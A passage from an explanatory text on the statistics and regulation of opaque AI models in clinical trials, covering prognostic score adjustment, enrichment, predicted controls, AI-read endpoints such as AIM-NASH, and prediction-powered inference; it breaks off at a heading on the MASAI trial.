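Schuler and colleagues tested their method on a completed trial of DHA, a fatty acid found in fish oil, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease. They trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on 6,919 earlier patients. Neither the original trial nor the new analysis found a benefit. The margin of error around the effect on the main test was 2.02 points without adjustment, 1.72 with 37 ordinary covariates, and 1.69 with those covariates and the forest's score. Adding the score to the covariates reduced the variance by only about 3%. Few trials adjust for as many as 37 covariates, though, and the score has the practical advantage of combining their information into one number.

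The researchers also calculated how large the trial would have needed to be if the score had been available when it was planned. The score's correlation with the outcome was 0.44 in past patients, which reduced the required sample size from 402 to 321. But one part of the cognitive test that patients took at the start had a correlation of 0.39 on its own. By the 1 − r² rule, adjusting for that result alone would have reduced the sample size to about 341, so most of the reduction did not require a random forest.

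Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, cites a similar reanalysis of AWARE, another Alzheimer's trial, in which a prognostic score lowered the unexplained variance by about 9% to 15% for selected outcomes. A reduction of that size would let a trial of 400 enroll 36 to 60 fewer participants. Both trials had finished before anyone calculated the scores, so neither enrolled fewer people. Schuler and colleagues also worked for Unlearn.AI, which developed the method under the name PROCOVA. This affiliation does not affect the validity of their proofs, but the size of the saving has to be measured, and a trial planned around a score would provide better evidence of it.

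### Regulators' reservations

In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the method for mid-stage and late-stage randomised trials with continuous outcomes. EMA agreed that unbiased estimates and control of type I error do not depend on the choice or performance of the prognostic model. It did not approve any particular way of building the model and declined to predict how much precision such models would add.

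EMA also identified a drawback of locking the network. An ordinary regression fits the weights for age and other covariates to the trial's own participants, while a locked network keeps the weights it learned from past patients. If the participants differ from those patients, a few ordinary covariates may do better than the network's score.

A poor score does most harm when investigators have relied on it to make the trial smaller. Suppose an unadjusted trial with 400 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The investigators expect a correlation of 0.5 between the score and the outcome, so they enrol 300. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, the chance of detecting the effect falls to 72%, and if it is zero, to 68%, although the risk of a type I error stays at 5%. EMA therefore recommends estimating the correlation on data that the model was not trained on, and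 allowing for a weaker correlation in the new trial.

In its guidance, FDA encourages companies to use earlier studies to form prognostic indices, but states that the guidance does not address machine learning methods for covariate adjustment. The status of a deep network's score is therefore less explicit in the United States than in Europe.

Some scores are far more opaque than a random forest that uses test results. Records from CBG-MEB (2023), the Dutch medicines regulator, include a 2021 request for a European opinion on adjusting cancer trials for a score that a deep network derives from microscope slides of patients' tissue. The trials would involve mesothelioma and liver cancer after surgery. Adjusting for such a score is mathematically the same as adjusting for age.

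At a meeting in May 2026, however, statisticians from European regulators called scores that combine several measurements problematic because they are not interpretable, and worried that each company would bring its own. They were also sceptical about making trials smaller, since a trial needs enough participants to study side effects and subgroups. Representatives of EFSPI, a federation of drug-industry statisticians whose minutes record the meeting (EFSPI, 2026), replied that it is unclear why a score must be interpretable if its only purpose is to improve precision.

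The industry's reply is correct for a difference between averages, because the estimate would be valid even if the score were a random number. The regulators have a better case with odds ratios, where the choice of score can change what the trial estimates. Being able to read the model would also help them judge, before a trial starts, whether a correlation found in past patients is likely to hold in new ones.

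EFSPI also argued that a score can make a smaller trial feasible without changing its population or endpoint, whereas a common alternative is to narrow the entry criteria.

### Enrichment

A score can serve as an entry criterion. Enrichment means selecting participants who are more likely to have the event that the trial counts or to respond to the drug. In the imaginary pneumonia trial, 11% of patients died on placebo and 8% on the drug. The trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a network selected patients with twice the risk and the drug prevented the same share of deaths, the rates would be 22% and 16%, and about 670 patients in each group would be enough.

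The comparison remains fair even if the network is wrong, because the investigators assign treatments at random after using the network to select participants. If its risk estimates were uninformative, the two groups would still be alike, but the patients would be no sicker than average and the investigators would lose the advantage they had hoped for.

However, the trial then tests the drug only in the kind of patient the network selects. The drug might prevent 6 deaths per 100 high-risk patients but fewer than 1 per 100 patients whose risk is 3%, and for these low-risk patients the side effects might outweigh the benefit. The drug might not work in them at all. If the network underestimates the risk for one ethnic group, the trial will enrol few people from that group and provide little evidence about them.

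Opacity matters more for entry criteria than for covariate adjustment. A doctor can recognise a patient over 65 with high urea, but she needs the same version of a particular network to recognise a patient it gives a risk above 15%. The investigators can publish the age and test results of the people they enrolled, but doctors can't use these to reproduce the network's selection exactly. If the drug works, doctors may need the network to decide who should get it, even though it was only meant to make the trial smaller.

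### The AMARANTH reanalysis

AMARANTH was a trial of lanabecestat, a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in making amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to *Turning failure into success*, it enrolled about 2,200 patients with early disease. *BACE1 Inhibitors for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the companies developing the drug ended AMARANTH and two related trials in 2018, after an independent assessment found that the trials were unlikely to meet their endpoints.

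Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, asked whether the drug had helped some of these patients. They trained a model on data from 256 people in a separate research project, using amyloid on a brain scan, grey matter density in one region, and a gene that raises the risk of the disease. They then applied the model to data collected before treatment to divide 1,354 AMARANTH patients into likely slow and likely rapid progressors. The researchers report how much weight the model gives each input, so it is not a black box, but an opaque model would raise the same questions.

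Among the slow progressors, patients on the higher dose declined 46% less than those on placebo on CDR-SOB, a scale that rates how dementia affects daily life (p = 0.016). If the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur in 1.6% of such comparisons. There was no significant effect in rapid progressors or at the lower dose. Slow progressors on the higher dose also did better than the placebo group on ADAS-Cog13, the cognitive test that was the trial's primary outcome, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37).

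The reanalysis has some strengths. The researchers did not train the model on AMARANTH's outcomes, and the model used only data from before treatment, so the comparison within each subgroup is still randomised. A statistical test also suggested that the treatment's effect on CDR-SOB over time differed between slow and rapid progressors. It is also plausible that removing amyloid helps only before the disease has done too much damage.

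But the researchers looked for a subgroup after they knew the trial had failed. Two doses, two types of patient and two scales make eight comparisons. If the drug did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.016 or lower would be about 12%. The comparisons overlap, so the true chance is probably smaller, but it is well above 1.6%. The published statistics also imply that the favourable comparison included only around 100 patients, because the trial stopped early and many never reached the two-year assessment.

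Vaghari and colleagues estimate that a new trial would need 82 slow progressors in each group, compared with 762 patients if it enrolled both types. This probably overstates the saving, because the calculation uses the effect found in the one subgroup where the drug seemed to work, and effects that stand out among several tend to be partly due to chance. If the true effect were half as large, the trial would need about 330 slow progressors in each group.

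Enrichment also moves costs from treatment to screening. *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* puts the two kinds of brain scan the model needs at $4,000 and $850 per person in the United States. If one candidate in three qualified, finding 164 participants would mean scanning nearly 500 people, for about $2.4 million.

A finding in a retrospective subgroup is a good reason to run another trial, but not to prescribe the drug. Investigators could keep the model fixed, name CDR-SOB as the endpoint and randomise new slow progressors. They could instead enrol both types of patient and plan a separate analysis of each. That trial would cost more, but it would show whether the model had identified the right patients.

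### Predictions in place of control patients

Some developers propose to use predictions instead of a placebo group. They often call the predicted course of each participant a digital twin. Every participant takes the drug, and the investigators compare what happened to each of them with what the model predicted would have happened without it:

estimated effect = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here Yᵢ is the number of points participant i lost, f(Xᵢ) is the loss the model predicted from data collected before treatment, and n is the number of participants. With this design, the trial needs fewer people, and nobody has to take a placebo for 18 months while their disease gets worse.

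Suppose the participants would lose 4 points on average without treatment, but the model predicts 5. If the drug has no effect, they still lose 4, and the drug appears to save 1 point. In a trial with a placebo group, the same error would cancel, because the model would predict 5 for both groups, both would lose 4, and the difference between them would be zero.

A model that ranks patients well can be an excellent covariate but a bad substitute for a placebo group. Covariate adjustment uses only the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, which stays the same if every prediction is 1 point too high. Replacing controls depends on the average level of the predictions, so it needs calibration.

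Enrolling more people doesn't help. If the differences between actual and predicted losses have a standard deviation of 8 points, the useless drug has these chances of producing a statistically significant result:

| Participants, all on the drug | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 24% |
| 400 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The chance should be 5% in every row. A larger trial measures the gap between outcome and prediction more precisely, but the gap comes from the model's error, not from the drug.

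Yang explains why good results on past patients cannot rule out such an error. Care may have improved since the model's training data were collected, the new participants may be healthier, or staff may measure the endpoint differently. The past studies may also have dealt differently with patients who stopped treatment. Nobody in the trial goes untreated, so its data cannot show how far off the predictions are.

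Understanding the model would only partly solve this. CURB-65 is transparent, and about 9% of the patients who scored 2 in the original study died. If better care had since reduced that death rate to 6%, a useless drug would appear to prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients in a trial that used the old figure in place of a control group. Someone who understands the model may notice that it depends on something that has changed, such as an outdated treatment, but still cannot know what would have happened to the participants without the drug.

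External controls, which are records of real patients from earlier trials or hospitals, can mislead in the same ways. They make most sense when the disease has a predictable course and the drug has a large effect. If nearly everyone with a disease dies within a year and most patients on a new drug survive, no plausible error in the prediction could explain the difference. Alzheimer's disease is a poor candidate because decline varies and the drugs' effects are small.

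Investigators who have no control group can at least work out how large the model's error would have to be to account for their result. They can also run the locked model on the placebo groups of several recent trials. If its average error ranged from −1 to +1 point across those trials, an apparent benefit of 1 point would be weak evidence that the drug works.

### Mixtures of real and predicted controls

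As a compromise, investigators can keep a small placebo group and add predicted controls to it. Suppose 200 people take the drug, 100 take placebo, and the investigators add 100 outcomes generated by the model. The real controls lose 4 points on average and the generated ones lose 5, so the combined average loss is 4.5. A drug with no effect would then appear to reduce the average loss by half a point. If all the outcomes have a standard deviation of 8 and the analysis treats the generated controls as real patients, the type I error rate is about 10% instead of 5%. In a trial ten times as large, it would be about 51%.

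More sophisticated methods use data from the real controls to set how much weight the predictions receive. *Bayesian Prognostic Covariate Adjustment With Additive Mixture Priors* (2023) starts with two possibilities, that the past data are a good guide to the control group or that they provide very little information about it. The analysis then shifts weight towards whichever fits the trial's own data better. In simulations, the method limited bias and gave more precise estimates than ordinary score adjustment.

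*Bayesian prognostic covariate adjustment* (2020) places an earlier version of the method between ordinary adjustment, which assumes nothing about the model, and a trial without controls, which treats the predictions as true placebo outcomes. According to the paper, the method controls type I error under weak assumptions. This may be acceptable in many trials, but it is a weaker guarantee than that of ordinary adjustment, which stays valid however bad the model is. Schuler and colleagues argue that methods that borrow past data directly generally increase power but cannot strictly control type I error.

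A small placebo group often fails to reveal moderate errors in the model's predictions. With 100 real controls and a standard deviation of 8 points, the group's average has a standard error of 0.8. If the model predicts 5 points and the true value is 4, a standard test would detect the difference only about 24% of the time. It would almost always detect an error of 4 points. The predictions are therefore most dangerous when they are slightly wrong, because the analysis will usually still rely on them.

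Investigators who want to give fewer people a placebo can achieve much of that reduction without counting predicted outcomes as control patients. They can assign two people to the drug for each one on placebo and use the score as a covariate. This allocation needs about 12.5% more participants than equal groups for the same precision, but adjusting for a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome reduces the number by 25%. A trial that would have needed 400 participants, with 200 on placebo, would then need about 338, with 113 on placebo. If the score turned out not to predict the outcome, the estimate would be less precise than planned, but an ineffective drug would be no more likely to appear effective.

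## Opaque models that measure trial endpoints

A prognostic score comes from data collected before treatment, so the drug cannot influence it. A model that measures the endpoint uses images or samples taken after treatment, and the drug may have changed how they look. Random assignment does not protect a trial from errors that arise at this stage.

### How reading errors reach the result

Suppose a trial judges a pneumonia drug by whether the infection is still present after a week. It is present in 40% of patients on placebo and 30% of patients on the drug. A network reads the follow-up X-rays with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it flags 80% of the patients who are still infected and, wrongly, 10% of those who have recovered. In each group, the share of patients it flags is:

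observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

This gives 0.32 + 0.06 = 38% on placebo and 0.24 + 0.07 = 31% on the drug. The drug's observed effect is 7 percentage points instead of the true 10. When the network makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here.

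Errors of this kind increase the number of patients a trial needs. An 80% chance of detecting the effect would take about 350 patients per group with perfect readings and about 720 with this network. The errors do not make a useless drug more likely to look effective. If the true rates are equal, the observed rates are equal too, and the risk of a type I error stays at 5%.

The trial is in much more trouble if the error rates differ between the groups:

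| True rates (placebo, drug) | Network's errors | Observed on placebo | Observed on drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30% | Same in both groups | 38% | 31% |
| 40%, 30% | Specificity 0.8 on the drug | 38% | 38% |
| 40%, 40% | Specificity 0.8 on the drug | 38% | 44% |
| 40%, 40% | Sensitivity 0.65 on the drug | 38% | 32% |

In the second row, a drug that works appears to do nothing. In the third, a useless drug appears harmful, and in the fourth it appears to help. As with predicted controls, a larger trial makes the false result more likely. The useless drug in the fourth row has about a 51% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit with 500 patients per group and 98% with 2,000.

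A drug could cause such differences in several ways. If it made a little harmless fluid collect around the lungs, a network that had learned to associate fluid with pneumonia would flag more recovered patients, lowering its specificity in the treated group. If it cleared fluid from the lungs without killing the bacteria, the network might miss more of the patients still infected. The network probably learned from patients who never took the drug, so its accuracy on their X-rays would reveal neither problem.

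Even if investigators hide from the network which treatment each patient received, the drug's effects remain visible in the image, and the network may misread fluid caused by the drug as pneumonia. A radiologist can make the same mistake, but she may recognise the fluid as a side effect, and a colleague can ask her why she still sees pneumonia. Investigators cannot get such an explanation from an opaque network, so they have to compare its readings with those of experts, separately in each treatment group.

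### The model as an independent or supporting reader

Trials often have two people read every image to guard against reading errors. A model could replace the second reader or only help decide when one is needed. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, compared these options using spinal X-rays from MEASURE 1 and PREVENT, two completed trials of the drug secukinumab. The patients had axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease in which new bone can join the vertebrae.

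Radiologists had graded 24 corners of each patient's vertebrae from 0 (normal) to 3 (joined to the next vertebra), so a patient's total score could range from 0 to 72. The endpoint was the change in this total over two years. The researchers, all at the drug company Novartis, trained networks on MEASURE 1 to find the vertebrae and grade the corners. The model's balanced accuracy (the share of corners graded correctly, averaged over the four grades) was only 65%, but a model that graded every corner 0 would score just 25%, despite grading about 81% of the corners correctly.

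They compared three arrangements:

- Two radiologists read every patient's X-rays, and an arbitration step settles disagreements.
- The model replaces the second radiologist as an independent reader, and its score counts towards the final result.
- The model acts as a supporting reader. If its total agrees with the first radiologist's, her score stands. If not, a second radiologist reads the X-rays, and any disagreement between the two radiologists goes to arbitration. The model's score never counts.

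| Arrangement | Patients needing a second human reader | Patients needing arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 48.92% |
| Model as independent reader | 0% | 59.83% |
| Model as supporting reader | 59.83% | 39.17% |

Which arrangement is cheapest depends on the price of arbitration, which may require a more senior reader or a repeat of both readings. If one arbitration costs as much as c second readings, the average cost per patient beyond the first reading is 1 + 0.4892c with two radiologists, 0.5983c with an independent model and 0.5983 + 0.3917c with a supporting model. The supporting model is cheaper than the independent one when:

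0.5983 + 0.3917c < 0.5983c, so c > 0.5983 / 0.2066 ≈ 2.9

It is cheaper than using two radiologists at any price c. At c = 3, the three arrangements cost about as much per patient as 2.47, 1.79 and 1.77 second readings.

Chen and colleagues then replaced their model with deliberately bad ones. One gave every corner a random grade from 0 to 3, which gives an average total of 36. As an independent reader, it raised the patients' mean score from about 10 to 18.90, close to the average of one random total and two human ones. As a supporting reader, it disagreed with the first radiologist so often that the cost rose to that of two radiologists, but the scores still came from humans.

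A second bad model graded every corner 0. Even as an independent reader, it changed the mean score much less than random grading did, because most corners are normal. But its failure is harder to notice. As a supporting reader, it agrees with the first radiologist whenever she finds no damage, so nobody checks whether she missed any. In PREVENT, where more than 90% of patients had a score of zero, most patients would effectively have only one reader.

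The trained model has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Two radiologists disagreed about 48.92% of patients, but only 39.17% went to arbitration when the model was a supporting reader. If disagreement was defined the same way in both cases, the model agreed with the first radiologist on the other 10% or so of patients, and the second radiologist's different opinion was missed.

The arrangements also led to different estimates of how much patients worsened over two years. The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

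| Trial and arrangement | Secukinumab | Control |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1, two radiologists | 0.56 (3.08) | 0.83 (3.62) |
| MEASURE 1, independent model | 0.49 (2.95) | 0.77 (3.68) |
| MEASURE 1, supporting model | 0.51 (3.11) | 0.78 (3.63) |
| PREVENT, two radiologists | 0.03 (0.53) | 0.09 (0.46) |
| PREVENT, independent model | 0.09 (1.51) | −0.10 (1.41) |
| PREVENT, supporting model | 0.01 (0.72) | 0.07 (0.48) |

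In MEASURE 1, all three methods gave nearly the same difference between the groups. In PREVENT, whose patients had much less spinal damage than the model's training patients, the independent model reversed the direction of the difference. It also added so much noise that a trial would need almost nine times as many patients to match the precision of two radiologists. The supporting model did much better, but judging by its standard deviations, a trial would still need about 50% more patients.

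Chen and colleagues conclude that a supporting reader preserves a trial's findings even when the model is bad. Their evidence for this is good for average scores but weak for treatment effects. Neither trial showed a significant difference between the groups on this endpoint, under any arrangement. A method that hid every real effect would also have produced these results, so the study cannot show that a real effect would survive. A difference was especially unlikely in MEASURE 1, because patients in the control group switched to secukinumab after 16 or 24 weeks, long before the two-year X-rays. The published treatment comparisons also use only the trained model, not the bad ones. A stronger test would use a trial in which human readers had found a clear effect.

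### AIM-NASH and liver biopsies

Regulators have accepted an opaque model for measuring trial endpoints in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), a liver disease in which fat causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of MASH drugs take liver samples before and after treatment, and pathologists grade them under the microscope for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), swollen or "ballooned" cells (0 to 2) and scarring, or fibrosis (0 to 4). Experts often disagree about these grades.

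AIM-NASH, developed by the Boston company PathAI, grades digital images of the samples. Its first networks, trained on 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists, mark fat, inflamed areas, ballooned cells and scar tissue on the image. Further networks, trained on grades from ten pathologists, convert these marks into grades. Training also estimated each pathologist's tendency to grade high or low so that the final tool could exclude this tendency. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model because a pathologist can display and check the marks. But she cannot recompute the grade herself, because the step from marks to grade is also a neural network.

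The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) accepts an AI tool for selecting participants and assessing endpoints in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials. One pathologist reviews each sample and accepts or rejects the tool's grades. This replaces the usual panel, in which two pathologists grade each sample and a third settles disagreements.

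The rule for rejecting AIM-NASH's grades gives the tool a lot of influence on the result. If the pathologist's own grade is within one point of the tool's, she accepts the tool's grade. If they differ by two points or more, a second pathologist reviews the sample, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's grade is final. In the main validation study, one-point disagreements occurred in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in only 0.27% to 1.83%. Yet one point can decide whether a patient counts as a success. A late-stage trial of the drug resmetirom, for example, counted patients as successes if their fibrosis improved by at least one stage without other features getting worse. AIM-NASH therefore has more influence than Chen and colleagues' supporting reader, whose grades never counted.

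### How well AIM-NASH agrees with pathologists

The validation studies measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

κ = 1 − (average gap between two sets of grades) / (average gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The main study used 1,501 samples from three completed trials and took a panel's grades as the reference. Eight other pathologists graded samples without the tool, at least three per sample, and six graded samples with it. The tool would pass if its users' kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of the pathologists working without it, after allowing for chance variation.

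| Feature | Pathologists without the tool | Pathologists with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooned cells | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

The tool passed on all four features and was clearly better than the individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooned cells, where human graders are least consistent. However, the last two columns are almost identical, so the pathologists' review hardly changed the accuracy of the grades, and a trial that uses AIM-NASH relies mainly on the tool itself. This is either because there was little the pathologists could improve or because of the one-point rule and automation bias.

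The comparison with individual pathologists is also a fairly easy test, since the tool is meant to replace a panel. The European Medicines Agency raised this point, and PathAI responded by combining several individual readings into a second panel. The tool's users agreed with the reference slightly less than the second panel did, but the difference was within the margin of 0.1.

AIM-NASH grades slides much more consistently than pathologists do. When three sites scanned the same slides, its grades agreed 85% to 91% of the time, while pairs of pathologists agreed 45% to 70% of the time. This helps in a trial because random grading errors hide real improvements. But a consistent tool can still make the same mistake every time. Pathologists who reviewed the same slides with the tool agreed almost perfectly with each other, as expected if they were all accepting its grade.

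The tool correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis than individual pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the patients outside those stages. A trial that used the tool to enrol only patients at these stages would therefore admit more ineligible patients. The regulators could not tell whether the tool's weakness in excluding stage 3 was systematic or due to chance.

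The main study also included few samples of mild disease. Only 0.8% of its samples, or about a dozen, had no inflammation, and 0.9% had no fibrosis. An effective drug should produce more such samples in the treated group than in the placebo group. If the tool grades them badly, its error rates will differ between the groups, which can hide a drug effect or create a false one.

### Completed trials graded again

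PathAI also applied the tool, without a pathologist's review, to samples from completed trials. In a mid-stage trial of resmetirom, by the tool's grades, 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooned cells. The trial's main pathologist had found 56% and 26%, and a second pathologist 42% and 19%. All three differences were statistically significant. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the drug's effect was significant with the tool but not with the pathologists' grades. In a trial of semaglutide, the tool's grades showed a clearer relationship between dose and response than the pathologists' grades did, but smaller effects at the lower doses.

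The European Medicines Agency was reassured that the changes went in both directions, and saw no sign that the tool biases results. This is reasonable evidence that the tool doesn't generally favour treatment, but weaker evidence that it is unbiased for any particular drug. The tool might overestimate improvement with one drug and underestimate it with another, depending on how each drug changes liver tissue.

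The question matters when AIM-NASH and the pathologists disagree. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* describes WAYFIND, a trial in people whose MASH had progressed to cirrhosis, or severe scarring. Semaglutide combined with two other drugs did not significantly improve fibrosis according to the pathologists' readings, but it did according to AIM-NASH's. The company argues that the trial would have met its primary endpoint if the investigators had planned to use the tool.

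The tool's more consistent grading may have revealed a real effect that pathologists' inconsistent grades hid. But the drugs could also have altered the tissue in a way that caused the tool to misgrade it, for instance by removing fat and changing the appearance of the surrounding scars. Investigators cannot tell which explanation is correct from the trial's overall results. They could ask a panel of pathologists, who know neither the treatment nor the tool's grades, to examine the patients whose classification changed. They could also follow the patients to see whether those the tool graded as improved had fewer liver complications.

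Some evidence suggests that the tool measures something that matters to patients. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that a finer-grained version of the tool's scores strongly predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis went without their disease progressing. It also found that, among patients classed as responders in the ATLAS trial, fibrosis improved more on treatment than on placebo. The second result is weaker evidence because selecting responders after treatment breaks the balance that random assignment created.

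### Conditions on the tool's use

The European opinion covers only the locked version of AIM-NASH and only images from the Aperio AT2 scanner. Drug companies must document any later change to the tool when they apply for approval, and a major change may require a new qualification. The opinion does not cover using the tool to decide whether a patient has developed cirrhosis when that is a trial's final endpoint.

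On 8 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI tool for drug development to receive this status. The agency described pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. It based its decision on evidence that grades produced with the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' grades did. In a press release, PathAI (2025) makes the stronger claim that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists". A company that uses the tool for its qualified purpose does not have to resubmit the evidence for it.

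The European Medicines Agency advises drug companies to check whether the drug's effect changes when they use the tool's grades instead of human grades for rejected samples. This check is worth doing, but it would miss most drug-related errors, because the pathologist rejects fewer than 2% of the tool's grades for any one feature and normally accepts a grade that is off by one point.

### Prediction-powered inference

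A better safeguard is to have experts grade a random sample of cases in each treatment group and use their grades to correct the model's average. This is called prediction-powered inference. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference (2026)* explains, the method uses predictions to gain precision, but what it estimates is still defined by the true outcome. For each group, the estimate is:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ ( Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ) )

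The first sum runs over all N patients in the group, and f(Xᵢ) is the model's reading for patient i. The second sum runs over the n patients who also have an expert reading, Yⱼ. The second term estimates the model's average error, and adding it corrects for that error.

Return to the pneumonia trial in which the network's lower specificity on the drug hid a real effect. Each group has 1,000 patients, and radiologists read a random 200 X-rays from each:

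- On placebo, the network flags 38% of all patients. Among the 200, the radiologists find pneumonia in 80 (40%) and the network in 76 (38%). The correction is +2 points, and the corrected rate is 40%.
- On the drug, the network also flags 38% of all patients. Among the 200, the radiologists find pneumonia in 60 (30%) and the network in 76 (38%). The correction is −8 points, and the corrected rate is 30%.

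The corrected difference is 10 points, which is the true effect. Investigators have to calculate the correction separately for each group. If they pooled the 400 X-rays, the average correction would be −3 points, both groups would have a corrected rate of 35%, and the effect would still be hidden.

The sample readings matched the true rates exactly in this example, but in a real trial they would vary by chance. The margins of error show what the network contributes:

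| Method | Estimated difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Network reads everyone, no correction | 0 points | ±4.3 |
| Radiologists read 200 per group, no network | 10 points | ±9.3 |
| Network reads everyone, corrected with the 200 | 10 points | ±8.3 |
| Radiologists read everyone | 10 points | ±4.2 |

The uncorrected network gives a precise but wrong answer. Correction makes the answer right on average, but the network is so inaccurate that it adds only about as much information as 50 more expert readings per group. A network with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in both groups would reduce the margin of error to 5.7 points, the same as having radiologists read about 530 X-rays per group.

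A very bad model can even make the basic version less precise than the expert readings alone. A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by giving the model a weight λ:

corrected average = expert average + λ × (model's average over all patients − model's average over the expert-read patients)

With λ = 1, this is the basic formula. If the model's readings are useless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the expert average. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is the variance from expert readings alone multiplied by 1 − r²(1 − n/N), where r is the correlation between the model's readings and the experts'. In the pneumonia example, the margin falls from 8.3 to 7.6 points.

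This formula also gives the number of expert readings a trial needs. Without a model, radiologists would have to read about 350 X-rays per group for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 30%. If the trial has 1,000 patients per group and uses a model with an r² of 0.5, they need to read only about 210 per group, or about 100 if r² is 0.8. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference (2026)* introduces a software package for planning studies this way.

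The method works for any model, however opaque, but it has conditions of its own:

- The investigators must choose the expert-read cases at random within each group, or with known probabilities that the analysis takes into account. Cases that a pathologist rejected do not qualify, because they are the ones where the model looked most wrong.
- The model must be locked, and its developers must not have trained it on the expert-read cases.
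- The experts must not know which treatment the patient received or how the model read the case. If they see the model's grade first, they may copy its errors, and the correction will be too small.
- The experts' reading must be an acceptable measure of the endpoint. If the drug misleads experts and the model in the same way, the correction cannot remove the error.
- The sample must be large enough for the usual margins of error to apply. Ten expert readings per group would not be.

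For AIM-NASH, this would mean sending a random sample of biopsies from each treatment group to a full panel that works without the tool. PathAI already plans to compare the tool's grades with panel grades for some samples from trials that use it. If the company chose those samples at random within each group, researchers could use the same comparison to correct a trial's result.

### Predicted outcomes as endpoints

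AIM-NASH grades damage already visible on the slide. Some researchers instead want to use a model's prediction of a future outcome as the endpoint, so that a trial can end years earlier. For example, a network might estimate from a heart tracing taken after treatment whether the patient will develop heart failure within five years. A measure that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate endpoint. The term is unrelated to surrogate models, which imitate opaque ones.

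Surrogate endpoints have misled doctors before. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, cite flecainide and encainide, drugs that reduced minor disturbances of heart rhythm but increased deaths. A surrogate must therefore do more than predict outcomes accurately in untreated patients. Once the tracing taken after treatment is known, knowing whether the patient received the drug must add no information about the outcome. This assumption fails if the drug harms or helps the heart in a way the tracing does not show, or if it changes the tracing without changing the risk.

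Dean and colleagues apply the idea to studies in which everyone receives the treatment. The model makes two predictions for each patient, one from a measurement before treatment and one from a measurement after it, and the average difference between them is the estimated effect. For example, if the measurements are two years apart, the model might predict heart failure seven years after the first and five years after the second, so that both predictions are for the same date. The earlier prediction replaces a control group, so this design has the weaknesses of trials without controls. Random assignment would remove the need for the earlier prediction, but the later one would still depend on the assumption about the drug.

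Testing that assumption requires observing outcomes in treated patients. Dean and colleagues therefore propose using prediction-powered inference to correct the estimate when the assumption is in doubt. They tested the approach on simulated data and on patients at risk of heart damage from cancer treatment. The correction needs only a small number of observed outcomes, which could make a study much cheaper. But if the outcome is heart failure within five years, researchers still have to follow those patients for five years.

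## Randomised trials of an opaque model itself

When a randomised trial tests a model as the treatment, the model's errors are part of the effect being measured, so the comparison is fair even if nobody understands the model. If the model is often wrong, or if doctors ignore it when it is right, the patients whose doctors use it will benefit less, and the result will reflect this. Errors in a model that measures an endpoint, by contrast, can bias a trial.

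### London's argument from drugs

Alex John London's 2019 comparison of models with aspirin and lithium rests on the view that theories of how treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors should rely on evidence that a treatment does work. London applies the same standard to models. His phrase "lethal prejudice" refers only to a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. Someone who showed that doctors make better decisions with a simpler model would have that assurance.

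Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable model's output even if nobody can explain it. But they also hold that a justified belief doesn't settle what the doctor should do. For example, a doctor could have a reliable estimate that a patient has a 42% risk of dying and still not know whether she would want intensive care.

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London by quoting the philosopher Thomas Grote's point that we cannot infer better patient outcomes from more accurate diagnosis. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, did not improve significantly when they had access to a language model that outscored them. Hatherley and colleagues add that opacity can further reduce the benefit of an accurate algorithm, because experts are more inclined to reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque.

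This is a strong objection to adopting a model on the grounds that it is accurate. It is much weaker against a model that has improved patients' outcomes in a trial, since those outcomes already reflect how doctors reacted to the model. London's analogy with drugs therefore supports testing outcomes more than it supports choosing the most accurate model.

### The MASAI trial

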